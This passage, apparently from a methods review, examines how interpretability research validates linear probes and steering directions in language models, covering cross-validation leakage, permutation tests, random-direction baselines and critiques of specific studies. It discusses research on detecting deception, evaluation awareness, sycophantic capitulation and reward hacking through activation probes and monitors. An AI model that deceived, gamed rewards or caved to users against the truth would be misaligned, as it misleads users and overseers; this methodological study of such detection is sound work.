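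Few behaviors have more than a handful of distinct modes, which limits what the test can establish. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applied Fomin's protocol to 29 datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 between held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 between random folds. If accuracy varied as much between modes, with a standard deviation of 0.27, the usual 95% interval for average accuracy would be about ±0.10 with 29 modes and ±0.43 with four. AUROC on well-matched modes should vary less, because only seven of the 29 datasets contain both classes and accuracy on a one-class dataset depends heavily on the threshold.

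Adding examples to each mode does not solve this, because the uncertainty comes from which modes the researcher happened to include. If a direction is useless, each mode is about as likely to score above 0.5 as below. Four independent modes would then all score above 0.5 one time in 16, and five would one time in 32. Scoring above 0.5 on all four modes therefore does not meet the usual 5% standard, although the sizes of the scores are also informative.

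### Selection outside the loop

A held-out score is valid only if, in each round, the researcher repeats every step that uses the labels, without the held-out examples. Ambroise and McLachlan showed what happens when this isn't done in a study of cancer diagnosis. Like a small contrastive dataset, their data had few examples and thousands of numbers for each. One set had 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them tumors, with activity levels for 2,000 genes. Researchers would pick the few most informative genes, train a classifier on them, and check it by leave-one-out.

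Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, shuffled the tumor and normal labels 20 times. When they selected genes using all the samples before running leave-one-out, the average error was close to zero for a set of 128 genes. As with the fMRI voxels, the test samples had helped select the genes. When they repeated the selection inside each round of cross-validation, the error rose to 40–45%, about what guessing gives with these class sizes.

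With the true labels, a simple classifier using three genes had a leave-one-out error of 6.5% when the genes were selected before any sample was left out, and around 15% after correction. On a second dataset of leukemia samples, the correction raised the error from zero to about 5%. The genes were therefore predictive in both datasets, but selecting them first understated the error. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) still lists this leak as a common one, and gives above-chance accuracy on random labels as a warning sign.

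Choosing a layer by its held-out score is a milder version of the same error. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* makes the same distinction for genes. Selecting them with all the samples causes the most severe bias, while building several gene sets from training data and keeping the one with the best validation score causes less. The bias depends on the number of options and the noise in each score. The best of 28 independent, meaningless scores averages about two standard deviations above chance. Neighboring layers give similar scores, so searching over 28 real layers inflates the best score by less.

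*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) searched over 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training datasets. It kept the best layer for each dataset by AUROC on one benchmark, then tested those six probes further. This design is sound as long as the evidence comes from the later tests and not from the benchmark used to select the probes.

When the signal is weaker, the choice of the best probe depends more on noise. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* chose the best of its deception probes on half of a dataset and scored it on the other half, and repeated this ten times. The same probe won every time on a dataset where the probes did well, but on one where they did poorly, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20.

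Choosing the sign of a direction on the test data inflates its score too. Reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC guarantees a score of at least 0.5, and pure noise would average about 0.57 with 20 positive and 20 negative test examples. The inflation shrinks as the test set grows. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which studies attacks that extract hidden text from a model, uses this measure for its shuffled-label controls, which stay near 0.50.

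Researchers can choose a layer without using the test data in several ways. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fixed it in advance at 60% of the model's depth for tests that left out whole continents or historical periods. *Grounding Probes* (2026) chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data, but chose a separate blending weight by searching 21 values on the evaluation data. Because every configuration used the same weight, this choice probably leaked little information, but the same cross-validation could have set the weight too.

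Nested cross-validation makes such choices within the training data. An inner round of splits compares the options, and an outer round scores the chosen one on examples used for neither training nor selection. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) set the regularization strength this way for a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples.

### Duplicates and filtering

Researchers can group examples by question and still miss duplicate activations. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), averaging activations over short or formulaic replies produced identical or nearly identical vectors. A random split spread these across the folds, and the probe scored well by matching each test vector to its duplicate in the training data. Only comparing the activations themselves would have revealed this leak, which was removed by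 keeping each cluster of duplicates in one fold.

Leaving out a whole dataset does not prevent leakage when a prompt appears in two datasets, because the copy in the other dataset stays in training. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, but wrote that leaving out datasets eliminates the leak. Removing duplicates before splitting would fix this and could lower the held-out score of 0.912.

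Filtering is harder to spot because it often happens before the analysis that a paper describes. Suppose a researcher runs leave-one-out on 200 meaningless pairs, discards the half that fail as "noisy", and runs it again on the rest. In high dimensions, roughly 90% of the remaining pairs would now separate, because the first run kept only pairs that agreed with the others by chance.

Ambroise and McLachlan encountered a milder form of this problem. After deleting the six colon samples with doubtful labels, they estimated almost no selection bias. They noted that this was expected, because almost any set of genes will do well once the hard-to-classify samples are gone. Filters that ignore both the labels and the activations, such as dropping replies that were cut off, do not have this problem.

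### Why a pooled score can fall below 0.5

Most leaks inflate a score, but leave-one-out can also push AUROC well below 0.5 when the activations carry no information about the labels. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, for instance, a heavily regularized logistic-regression probe would then give nearly the same output for every input, close to the share of positives in its training data. That share is 49/99 (about 0.495) when a positive example is left out and 50/99 (about 0.505) when a negative one is. Each round tests only one example, so the researcher has to pool the scores from all 100 rounds to compute an AUROC. Every positive example then scores below every negative one, so the AUROC is 0.

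Real probes are less extreme. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) ran regularized logistic regression on random data and got an average AUROC of 0.23. A researcher who mistook this for a real direction with the wrong sign would reverse it and report 0.77. In *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) had already found values below 0.3 with ten-fold cross-validation.

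This problem can be fixed by keeping the class balance the same in every round, or by comparing only scores from the same round. Austin and colleagues also drop a random example of the opposite class each time. Parker and colleagues compute an AUROC within each fold and average them. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) recommends leaving out one positive and one negative example together, which leaving out a contrastive pair already does. The problem mainly affects trained probes, because a plain dot product with a difference of means has no intercept that depends on the class balance.

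### The capitulation direction

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, September 2026) applies most of these precautions to one candidate direction. A model capitulates when it gives a correct answer, the user objects, and it switches to a wrong one. Aamir and Bin Adil asked two small models trivia questions and followed each answer with one of four scripted objections: a simple "Are you sure?", a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a claim that everyone else disagreed. Qwen2.5-1.5B capitulated 41.8% of the time, and Llama-3.2-1B 43.1%.

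They then looked for a direction that predicts the switch. At every layer, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its second answer. The model switches more on some questions than on others, so a plain difference of means could reflect the topic rather than the switch. They therefore used only questions on which the model had switched after some objections and held firm after others. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it switched, then averaged these differences over questions.

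The pilot on Qwen had 26 examples of each outcome, from 13 questions. The direction reached an AUROC of 0.814 on the examples used to extract it, and it scored 0.7 to 0.8 at every layer. That uniformity was suspicious, since a real signal would probably be stronger at some layers than at others. The examples for one question share almost all their text, so Aamir and Bin Adil left out whole questions rather than single examples, and the score fell to 0.53. As the sample grew from 52 examples to 355, the in-sample score at the selected layer also fell, from 0.79 to 0.62, as expected from the self-term.

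Before the main test, they required the direction to reach 0.70 with whole questions held out and to exceed the average score from shuffled labels by two standard deviations. As a positive control, they ran the same procedure on a contrast that certainly exists, between prompts with an objection and prompts without one.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with both outcomes | 48 | 40 |
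| In-sample AUROC | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| AUROC with whole questions held out, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Preset bar | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Positive control, questions held out | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models failed. Llama's direction did no better than shuffled labels might, and Qwen's cleared that threshold by 0.008.

Even Qwen's small excess over the threshold is doubtful, because it comes from the best of 28 layers and the threshold appears to come from shuffled scores at single layers, with no correction for choosing the best one. The wording of the objections could also produce the excess. The same question and first answer precede all four objections, so within a question, prompts that led to switching differ from those that did not only in the objection's wording. Qwen switched 49.7% of the time after "Are you sure?" but 37.7% after the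 emotional appeal. Based on the published counts, a rule that ignored the model's activations and ranked examples only by objection would have an AUROC of about 0.56 for Qwen and 0.57 for Llama. Holding out questions does not remove this effect, because every objection still appears in training, but holding out one objection at a time would test for it.

Both problems raise the scores, so they make the failure to reach 0.70 more convincing. The small number of questions lowers the scores, which makes the failure less convincing. If the differences between prompts have an effective dimension of 100, we would expect a score of 0.58 from 48 questions even if the ideal direction ranked about 72% of pairs correctly. With an effective dimension of 10, the ideal figure would be about 64%. The perfect score on the positive control shows that the code works. It doesn't show that the test could find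 a modest effect, because the presence of a whole extra message is a huge contrast that a few questions are enough to capture.

The shuffled labels also scored oddly low in Llama's positive control. They averaged 0.467 over 20 shuffles, more than three standard errors below 0.5. Aamir and Bin Adil do not explain this, and the class-balance effect is an unlikely cause because their method fits no intercept.

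The study rules out a strong, easily estimated direction at one token position in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It leaves open larger models, other token positions, individual attention heads and nonlinear probes. Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to test whether removing the direction would stop the model from capitulating, but only if the direction met their criterion. It did not, so they never ran that experiment.

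## What should a separation score or steering effect be compared with?

A chance-level AUROC of 0.5 is often too low a baseline for a direction used to detect a behavior, and an effect of zero is often too low for one used to steer it. A direction built from meaningless labels can separate all the examples it was built from, and a probe can detect sentiment from the activations of a network with random weights. In one experiment, random directions changed a model's sycophancy score by about a quarter as much as the real direction did.

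A fair baseline is the result of running the same procedure after removing whatever the claim is about. Researchers can do this in several ways, and a direction can beat one of the resulting baselines but not another.

| Comparison | What it preserves | What it destroys | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | The length of the vector | Any link to the activations or labels | A push of this size does not have this effect in just any direction |
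| Random direction matched to the covariance of the activations | Length, and the tendency to lie where activations vary | The labels and the fitting procedure | The direction does more than a typical direction of variation |
| Shuffled labels, direction recomputed | The examples and the whole procedure | The link between examples and labels, and any pairing | The two sets differ systematically in some way |
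| Sign flips within pairs | The examples, the procedure and the pairing | Which member of each pair is positive | The pairs differ in a consistent direction |
| Randomized model weights | The architecture, texts, labels and procedure | Whatever the model learned in training | Training contributed to the result |

### Random directions

A researcher can draw a random direction by filling a vector with independent normal random numbers and rescaling it to the length of the extracted direction. In D dimensions, its cosine with any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/√D, which is 0.014 for the 5,120-number activations of Qwen3-14B, so almost every draw is nearly at right angles to the extracted direction. Random directions are easy to outperform because activations vary appreciably in far fewer than 5,120 directions, and a random vector has little overlap with those.

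A stricter comparison uses random directions with the same covariance as the activations. One way to generate such a direction is to subtract the average from each activation, multiply each result by a separate random normal number, and add them all up. If the activations differ mainly by topic, many of these directions will track topic too.

Eftekharizadeh (2026, *What Would Falsify It?*) found a direction that passed this comparison but failed a stricter one. Before each multiple-choice question, he added a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. He then fixed the model's answer to that option and asked the model to explain it. In Llama-3.2-3B, he fitted directions for the option named in the sentence. These directions explained about 95% of the variance in held-out differences between prompts that named different options.

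Ablating the direction shifted the model's next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation. The shift was only 0.28% of what naming a different option would have caused, but it exceeded the effect of covariance-matched directions in all three runs. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the option labels and refitted the directions with the same procedure. The refitted directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it did not depend on which option the sentence named. Scrambling also changes which options the fit compares, so it does not perfectly isolate the option's identity.

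Two directions of equal length can still produce edits of different sizes, because the activation may have a larger component along one than along the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, the covariance-matched ablations removed about 1.9 times as much as the real one, so the real direction outperformed them with a smaller edit. In Llama-3.2-1B, the real direction outperformed both the scrambled-label and covariance-matched directions when the intervention replaced the activation's component along each direction with the value from another prompt. But the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the scrambled-label edits and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones, which could explain the result.

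### Shuffled labels and the DiProPerm test

The direction-projection-permutation test, or DiProPerm, turns shuffled labels into a formal test. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, designed it for data with many dimensions and few examples:

1. Direction: compute a direction from the labeled examples, such as the difference of means.
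2. Projection: score every example along it and reduce the scores to one statistic T, such as the gap between the two averages.
3. Permutation: shuffle the labels, recompute the direction from scratch, score the examples again and record the new statistic. Repeat this B times.
4. Compute p = (1 + b) / (B + 1), where b is the number of shuffled statistics at least as large as T.

Each time the researcher shuffles the labels, they have to repeat every step that used the labels, including any search for the best layer. Aamir and Bin Adil appear not to have repeated this search when they set the threshold for their capitulation direction.

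Wei and colleagues used a linear classifier to separate two sets of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution. The classifier separated them well, but it separated sets with shuffled labels about equally well.

The 1 in the formula stands for the original labeling, which is one of the possible shuffles. In *diproperm*, a software package for the test, Allmon, Marron and Hudgens (2020) instead describe the p-value as the share of shuffled statistics above the original, which can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that testing every possible shuffle could never give zero, and that using this share understates p-values by about 1/B. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the 1 is exact if the shuffles are all distinct and exclude the original labeling and its equivalents. With 20 shuffles, the smallest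 p-value the formula gives is 1/21, or about 0.048.

### Sign flips within pairs

For contrastive pairs, the researcher can swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. Each swap reverses the sign of the difference dᵢ but leaves |dᵢ|² unchanged, so every flipped dataset has the same average self-term as the original, and only the cross-terms vary. An in-sample score can therefore be used as evidence when it is compared with the scores from the flipped datasets. The average in-sample gap and the average leave-one-out gap give the same p-value, because they differ only by a rescaling and a constant that the flips do not affect.

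The earlier example of 100 pairs with a modest real shift had an average in-sample gap of about 45, of which 41 came from the self-term. Flipped datasets would have an average gap of about 41 with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the gap with the real labels would be more than four standard deviations above that average. The share of pairs separated would not reveal the effect, because it would be 100% with the real labels and with practically every set of flipped ones, which gives a p-value of 1. The test therefore needs a statistic that is not already at its maximum when the labels are flipped.

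Shuffling labels freely across examples suits unpaired data but can hide a real difference in paired data. Free shuffling puts both examples from many pairs on the same side, so the content of their questions no longer cancels. If question content varies nine times as much as everything else in the activations, the average gap is about ten times as large under free shuffling as under sign flips.

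### What the test assumes

A permutation test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, every relabeling the researcher might draw is as likely as the original labeling. The null hypothesis in DiProPerm is that positive and negative examples come from the same distribution, while in a sign-flip test it is that the two members of each pair are interchangeable.

A test can reject the null hypothesis even when two sets of scores have the same mean. Wei and colleagues compared two such sets, one of them drawn from a distribution with heavier tails. A test based on the gap between the means found no difference, but a test that divided the gap by the spread of the scores, much as d′ does, rejected the null hypothesis. That rejection was correct because the distributions differed, but a researcher could easily mistake it for a shift in the mean.

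Near-copies also break exchangeability. If ten examples share a template, their activations tend to move together, so flipping their signs independently makes the shuffled results vary less than they should. Flipping all the examples from a template together solves this but needs enough templates. With five templates, there are 32 sign patterns. Reversing all five signs leaves the gap unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

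Confounds are the most serious limitation. If every positive answer begins with "No" and every negative one with "Yes", the two answers in a pair are not interchangeable, even if the model has no representation of the behavior. The test would correctly detect a difference, but it could come from the first word alone. A small p-value therefore makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not show whether the difference comes from the behavior or a confound.

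When an effect is strong, random shuffles that leave most labels in place retain part of the real difference and raise the shuffled statistics. *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations* (2021) therefore recommends balanced permutations, in which each new group draws equally from both original groups. They make the test much more powerful when the effect is large, and Allmon and colleagues made them their default. But the original labeling is not balanced, so the usual proof that the p-value is exact does not apply.

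### Control tasks and untrained networks

Shuffling each example's label separately would not detect a probe that memorizes a label for each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed this problem in probes of ELMo, an early language model. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word, and the memorized tags remain correct in new sentences, so testing on held-out sentences would not reveal the memorization.

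A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang called the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A small neural network reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, for a selectivity of 4.5. ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), which suggests that the first layer's advantage came from word identity.

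They also randomized part of the model. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input, almost as high as on the second trained layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. From accuracy alone, one would conclude that training had added almost nothing to the second layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorize each word's tag, which makes it a different kind of task from the one it is meant to calibrate.

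*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, so position alone does not explain their scores.

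*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks would produce plausible explanations even of random networks. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of brain locations tested found some that appeared to respond. Researchers should therefore run the whole method on a system that lacks the proposed mechanism and report how far the real result exceeds the result from that system.

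One of its examples concerns sentiment in BERT, a language model from 2018. Linear probes were trained to tell positive film-review sentences from negative ones, using BERT's activations averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. Under ten-fold cross-validation, the probes did much better than chance at every layer. But when the procedure was repeated on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the trained model's probe accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can use words such as "awful", which predict sentiment without any further processing.

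This does not show that BERT ignores sentiment. The gap between trained and random networks widened in later layers, and a probe on averaged activations may be a poor way to measure what training added. Randomizing the weights also does little to test steering, because a random network does not produce the behavior being steered.

### SteerCheck

Luo, Liang and Xuan (*STEERCHECK*, 2026) tested a steering direction against three kinds of comparison. The direction was a difference of means, applied at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and intended to make the model less sycophantic. They measured its effect on 128 forced-choice questions as the change in the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer, on a logit scale.

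Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees, so they matched directions by side effects rather than length. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far steering shifted the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts. They adjusted the strength of every direction until this divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the direction's effect on sycophancy. The 960 comparison directions included 320 that were purely random, 320 that were random within the eight leading principal components of the activations, and 320 that came from sign flips within the original pairs.

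| | Average-effect test | Directions matching or beating the original | 95th percentile of effects | Spread (standard deviation) of cosines with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Pass | 0 of 320 | 2.35 | 0.014 |
| Principal components | Pass | 0 of 320 | 3.84 | 0.338 |
| Sign flips | Fail | 4 of 320 | 4.12 | 0.577 |

The original direction had an effect of 4.23. Random directions averaged 1.12, or 26.5% of that, so zero would have been the wrong baseline. Random directions are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so effects that reverse with the direction cancel out in the average. The 1.12 must therefore come from disruption that raises the score either way. If the original effect had included the same 1.12, reversing the direction would have given about −2.0. Luo and colleagues measured −3.90, so nearly all of the original effect depended on the direction's sign,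 and much less than a quarter of it was generic disruption.

Four directions from sign flips beat the original, which gives p = 5/321, or 0.016. This narrowly missed the threshold of 0.01 set in advance. The original would have passed if two had beaten it instead of four.

### Why sign-flipped directions resemble the original

After the test, Luo and colleagues reconstructed all the comparison directions and measured their cosines with the original. Of the sign-flipped directions, 25.3% had a cosine of at least 0.5. The four that beat the original were nearly the same as it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

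A short calculation explains the resemblance. Let u be the original direction scaled to length one, and let pᵢ = dᵢ · u be the part of pair i's difference that lies along it. A sign-flipped direction is

w = (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢ dᵢ

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Writing "rms" for the root mean square (square the values, average them and take the square root):

- The component of w along u is (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢ pᵢ. It averages zero, with a standard deviation of rms(pᵢ)/√N.
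- The length of w is typically about rms(|dᵢ|)/√N.
- The cosine is the first divided by the second, so √N cancels and its standard deviation is about

A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(|dᵢ|)

The quantity A measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the average difference. In the Qwen experiment it was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, A predicted the simulated spread with a correlation of 0.979, and the spread was always at least 0.44. All 21 came from two related generations of Qwen models.

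Adding pairs does not fix the problem. It shortens the sign-flipped vectors, but matching the side effects scales them back up. If every pair differs by exactly the same vector, A is 1 and every sign-flipped direction points exactly along or against the original. About half would steer just as well as the original, so a perfectly consistent contrast would always fail. The in-sample test avoids this because it uses the vectors' length, which the rescaling discards.

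With ordinary sign flips, the test keeps false positives at the stated rate if the pairs are exchangeable, but it has low power to detect a real effect. Balanced flips, with equal numbers of plus and minus signs, would help because they cancel whatever all the pairs share.

The overlap does not fully justify treating the original direction as special. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 directions by their cosine with the original. Those around 0.30 had 73% of the original effect, and those around 0.69 had 91%. Many directions that differ considerably from the original therefore steer almost as well, which undermines any claim that this exact direction is special. The groups mix three kinds of direction that may differ in other ways, so the pattern is only descriptive.

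Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose 109 combinations of model, behavior, layer and strength using validation data, then tested them on held-out questions. The steering vectors raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124, while random and sign-flipped directions averaged close to zero. The average for sign-flipped directions is uninformative because the effects of directions resembling the original and those resembling its opposite cancel out, so the upper end of the distribution is a better guide. The steering vectors' effects exceeded the 97.5th percentile for random directions of equal length in 105 of the 109 cases. They exceeded the 97.5th percentile for sign-flipped directions in only 79 cases, including 17 of the 32 on Llama 3.1. These percentiles are rough because they are based on 20 draws per case.

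### A split verdict and mixed transfer

SteerCheck's full criterion also guarded against harmful effects on individual questions. For each direction, Luo and colleagues took the seventh-lowest effect among the 128 questions. For the original direction this was −1.5, so steering moved the model the wrong way by at least 1.5 on at least seven questions. The original direction had a large average effect that random directions could not match, but it did not meet the full standard for specificity because it failed this part against all three kinds of comparison.

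The audit builds and tests directions on differently named sets of examples, but the paper does not state whether these sets share any rows. Any overlap would probably favor the original direction over the comparisons. That could make the two passes less convincing, but it would not explain the failure against sign flips.

In a follow-up using statements from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the team built new directions from 512 examples and tested them on 1,024 others that shared no claims with the first 512. In Qwen3-14B, steering raised the preference for the correct answer by 0.37, and reversing the direction lowered it by 0.90, but the number of correct answers did not improve reliably. DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed no reliable improvement on either measure, and in Gemma-3-27B the preference shifted away from the correct answer.

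They then tested the Qwen and DeepSeek directions on 64 new science facts. Each fact appeared once with a user asserting a wrong answer and once with a user asserting the correct one. A direction that simply makes the model disagree appears to reduce sycophancy in the first case but makes the model's answers worse in the second. Two models and two scoring methods gave four tests. Steering improved the score against wrong users in all four, but in three it also lowered the score with correct users, as a general tendency to disagree would. In the remaining test, on Qwen, the preference scores improved but accuracy against wrong users fell from 79.7% to 78.1%.

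Human ratings of free-form answers reversed the ranking of the models. When users were wrong, steering increased how often DeepSeek gave correct facts by 17 percentage points, without a significant loss when users were correct. Qwen's gain was 2 points, which could have been chance. A test that included only wrong users and one scoring method would have missed most of these disagreements.

### Why failing a strict comparison is not evidence of no effect

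A direction can fail a significance test because the test uses too few draws. Luo and colleagues first used 100 draws of each kind. With a correction for three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no direction could have met the 0.01 threshold.

Even with enough draws, the test may miss effects of a realistic size. To check this, they built artificial directions with known cosines to the gradient of the behavior score, the direction in which a tiny step raises the score fastest. Under a somewhat different pass rule, the average-effect test detected these directions at a cosine of 0.20 but not at 0.15. The real steering direction had a cosine of 0.154. They did not measure the sensitivity of the test for harm to individual questions.

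Positive controls show that a test can be passed. A direction for continuing English text in French met the full criterion in both Qwen and DeepSeek. But that experiment used balanced flips and 512 test questions, so it does not show that the original version of the test was as easy to pass. The direction also no longer met the criterion in either model when a sensitivity analysis allowed the odds of the two orientations within a pair to differ from even by a factor of 1.1.

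Eftekharizadeh treats a failed comparison as "not established", because the model may use the information at another layer, in another direction or in a nonlinear form. A failed comparison alone doesn't show that an effect is negligible. A researcher also has to say how large an effect would matter and show that the confidence interval excludes it. In Qwen3-1.7B, ablating the direction for the option named by the expert had an estimated effect of 0.0000 (95% interval −0.0029 to 0.0030), on a scale where 1 is the effect of naming a different option. For this ablation at this layer, the interval rules out effects larger than about 0.3% of the effect of naming a different option.

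## How do steering and representation engineering papers validate their directions?

Well-known papers on steering and representation engineering mostly test their directions on examples not used to compute them. They show in-sample separation mainly in plots, as illustration. But the two sets of examples often share a benchmark, a template, or a language model that wrote both sets or graded the results, which weakens the validation.

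The works compared below are a selection of influential methods and recent examples, so they can't show how common each practice is. Joshi and colleagues' count can't either, because it covers the wording of claims, not the choice of test data.

### Plots of the construction data

Im and Li plotted their corrigibility examples along each direction to explain why principal components had steered poorly. They ranked the methods by accuracy on held-out questions, so the ranking did not depend on the plot.

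*Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), a software toolkit for steering, colors each word of a text by its dot product with a direction. The paper's example uses a hallucination direction for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and five pairs of sentences, such as one sentence that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and another that puts it in Rome. At layer 18, the false words stand out. The sentences are new, but there are only five pairs, and the team chose layer 18 from plots of one pair across 31 layers. The team uses the picture to demonstrate the software, and it is weak evidence that the direction detects hallucination.

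The plots in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) are better evidence than they may look. The researchers told Llama 3.2-3B to play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They added a default assistant and asked every persona the same ten questions about omitting information. They then averaged the activations over each persona's answers to get 16 vectors. The deceptive personas separated cleanly from the honest ones along the first principal component of these vectors.

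Mahadik and Skapars computed the principal component without labels, whereas a difference of means would separate so few vectors under almost any labeling. Of the 6,435 ways to label eight of the 15 roles deceptive, only two put all eight at one end of a given line, so random labels would split cleanly about once in 3,200 tries. For their sycophancy axis, with five personas on each side, the probability is about one in 126.

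The choice of personas could also explain this result. The researchers picked some personas closely associated with the behavior and others opposed to it, so the largest variation among them was always likely to follow that contrast. The plot shows that the model answers differently when told to play a cover-up operator than when told to play a fact checker. It doesn't show that the axis would detect deception nobody had asked for, which Mahadik and Skapars tested separately on ten outside datasets.

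### Held-out items from the same source

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make Meta's LLaMA-7B more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Each question comes with several true and several false answers. Their procedure was:

1. Split the questions into two halves.
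2. Within one half, train a probe on each attention head (a component that carries information between tokens), using four-fifths of the data, and rank the heads by accuracy on the remaining fifth.
3. For each of the best heads, compute the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, using the whole half.
4. Add these directions while the model answers the questions in the other half.
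5. Swap the halves and combine the results.

The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always declining to comment. Steering raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%. Random directions reached 31.2%, even though Li and colleagues tuned the steering strength in the same way. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

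The direction used on each question was computed only from other questions. The team did choose the number of attention heads and the intervention strength on 81 TruthfulQA questions that also appear to count toward the final score, but this leak is too small to explain the result. Alpaca's share of true answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%, a gain of about 277 questions. Even if the answers to all 81 tuning questions had changed from false to true, about 196 of the 277 would have come from other questions.

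Another figure in the paper, the 83.3% accuracy of the best head's probe, is less reliable. Li and colleagues contrast it with how often the model gave true answers, which was about 40 points lower. They describe splitting the data for this experiment randomly by question–answer pair rather than by question, so one true answer could be in the training set while a paraphrase of it was in the validation set. They also report only the best of 1,024 heads. This selection is a minor problem, because with about 1,180 validation pairs, picking the best of 1,024 uninformative heads would add only about five points if the answers were independent. The paraphrases could matter more, but the published numbers aren't enough to estimate by how much.

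The same people also wrote both halves of TruthfulQA, in the same style. A direction that made the model more willing to reject a question's premise would score well on much of the benchmark, since the right answer is often that nothing happens or that no such thing exists. Li and colleagues stress that TruthfulQA covers one aspect of truth, avoiding common misconceptions, and their narrower claim fits the evidence.

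Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition raises the same issue because its 50 held-out test questions have the same multiple-choice format as the pairs used to extract the directions. Im and Li repeated this design for seven behaviors. They chose the layer in an ablation study, picked the strength from six values on a validation set, and reported accuracy on a separate test set. With the difference of means, accuracy ranged from 62% for wealth-seeking to 90% for corrigibility and refusal. Every accuracy they report is an even percentage, which suggests that they also used 50 test questions. If so, the difference of means' eight-point lead over the trained classifier on corrigibility amounts to four questions.

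Many of these questions come from a collection that Anthropic had language models write, so the construction and test questions share the same kind of author as well as the same format. Im and Li also ran an open-ended test in which GPT-4 scored the replies. This test complements the multiple-choice one because it has no answer letters, but its results depend on GPT-4's judgment.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. They built directions for the related concepts of taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding, built the direction from 60 pairs and tested it on the other 20. For all three concepts, in every layer they examined, all 20 positive sentences scored above their partners. They concluded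 that the concepts have "reliable linear representations" in the models.

They held out the test pairs, so the self-term doesn't affect these scores. But a perfect score on 20 pairs has a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 83%. The test also compares each sentence with its partner, whereas a monitor has to score a text that has no partner. And the held-out pairs were constructed the same way as the others. In the three sample pairs for shortcuts, every positive sentence contains "so I can" and every negative one contains "so I should", so checking only for the word "can" would classify all six sentences correctly.

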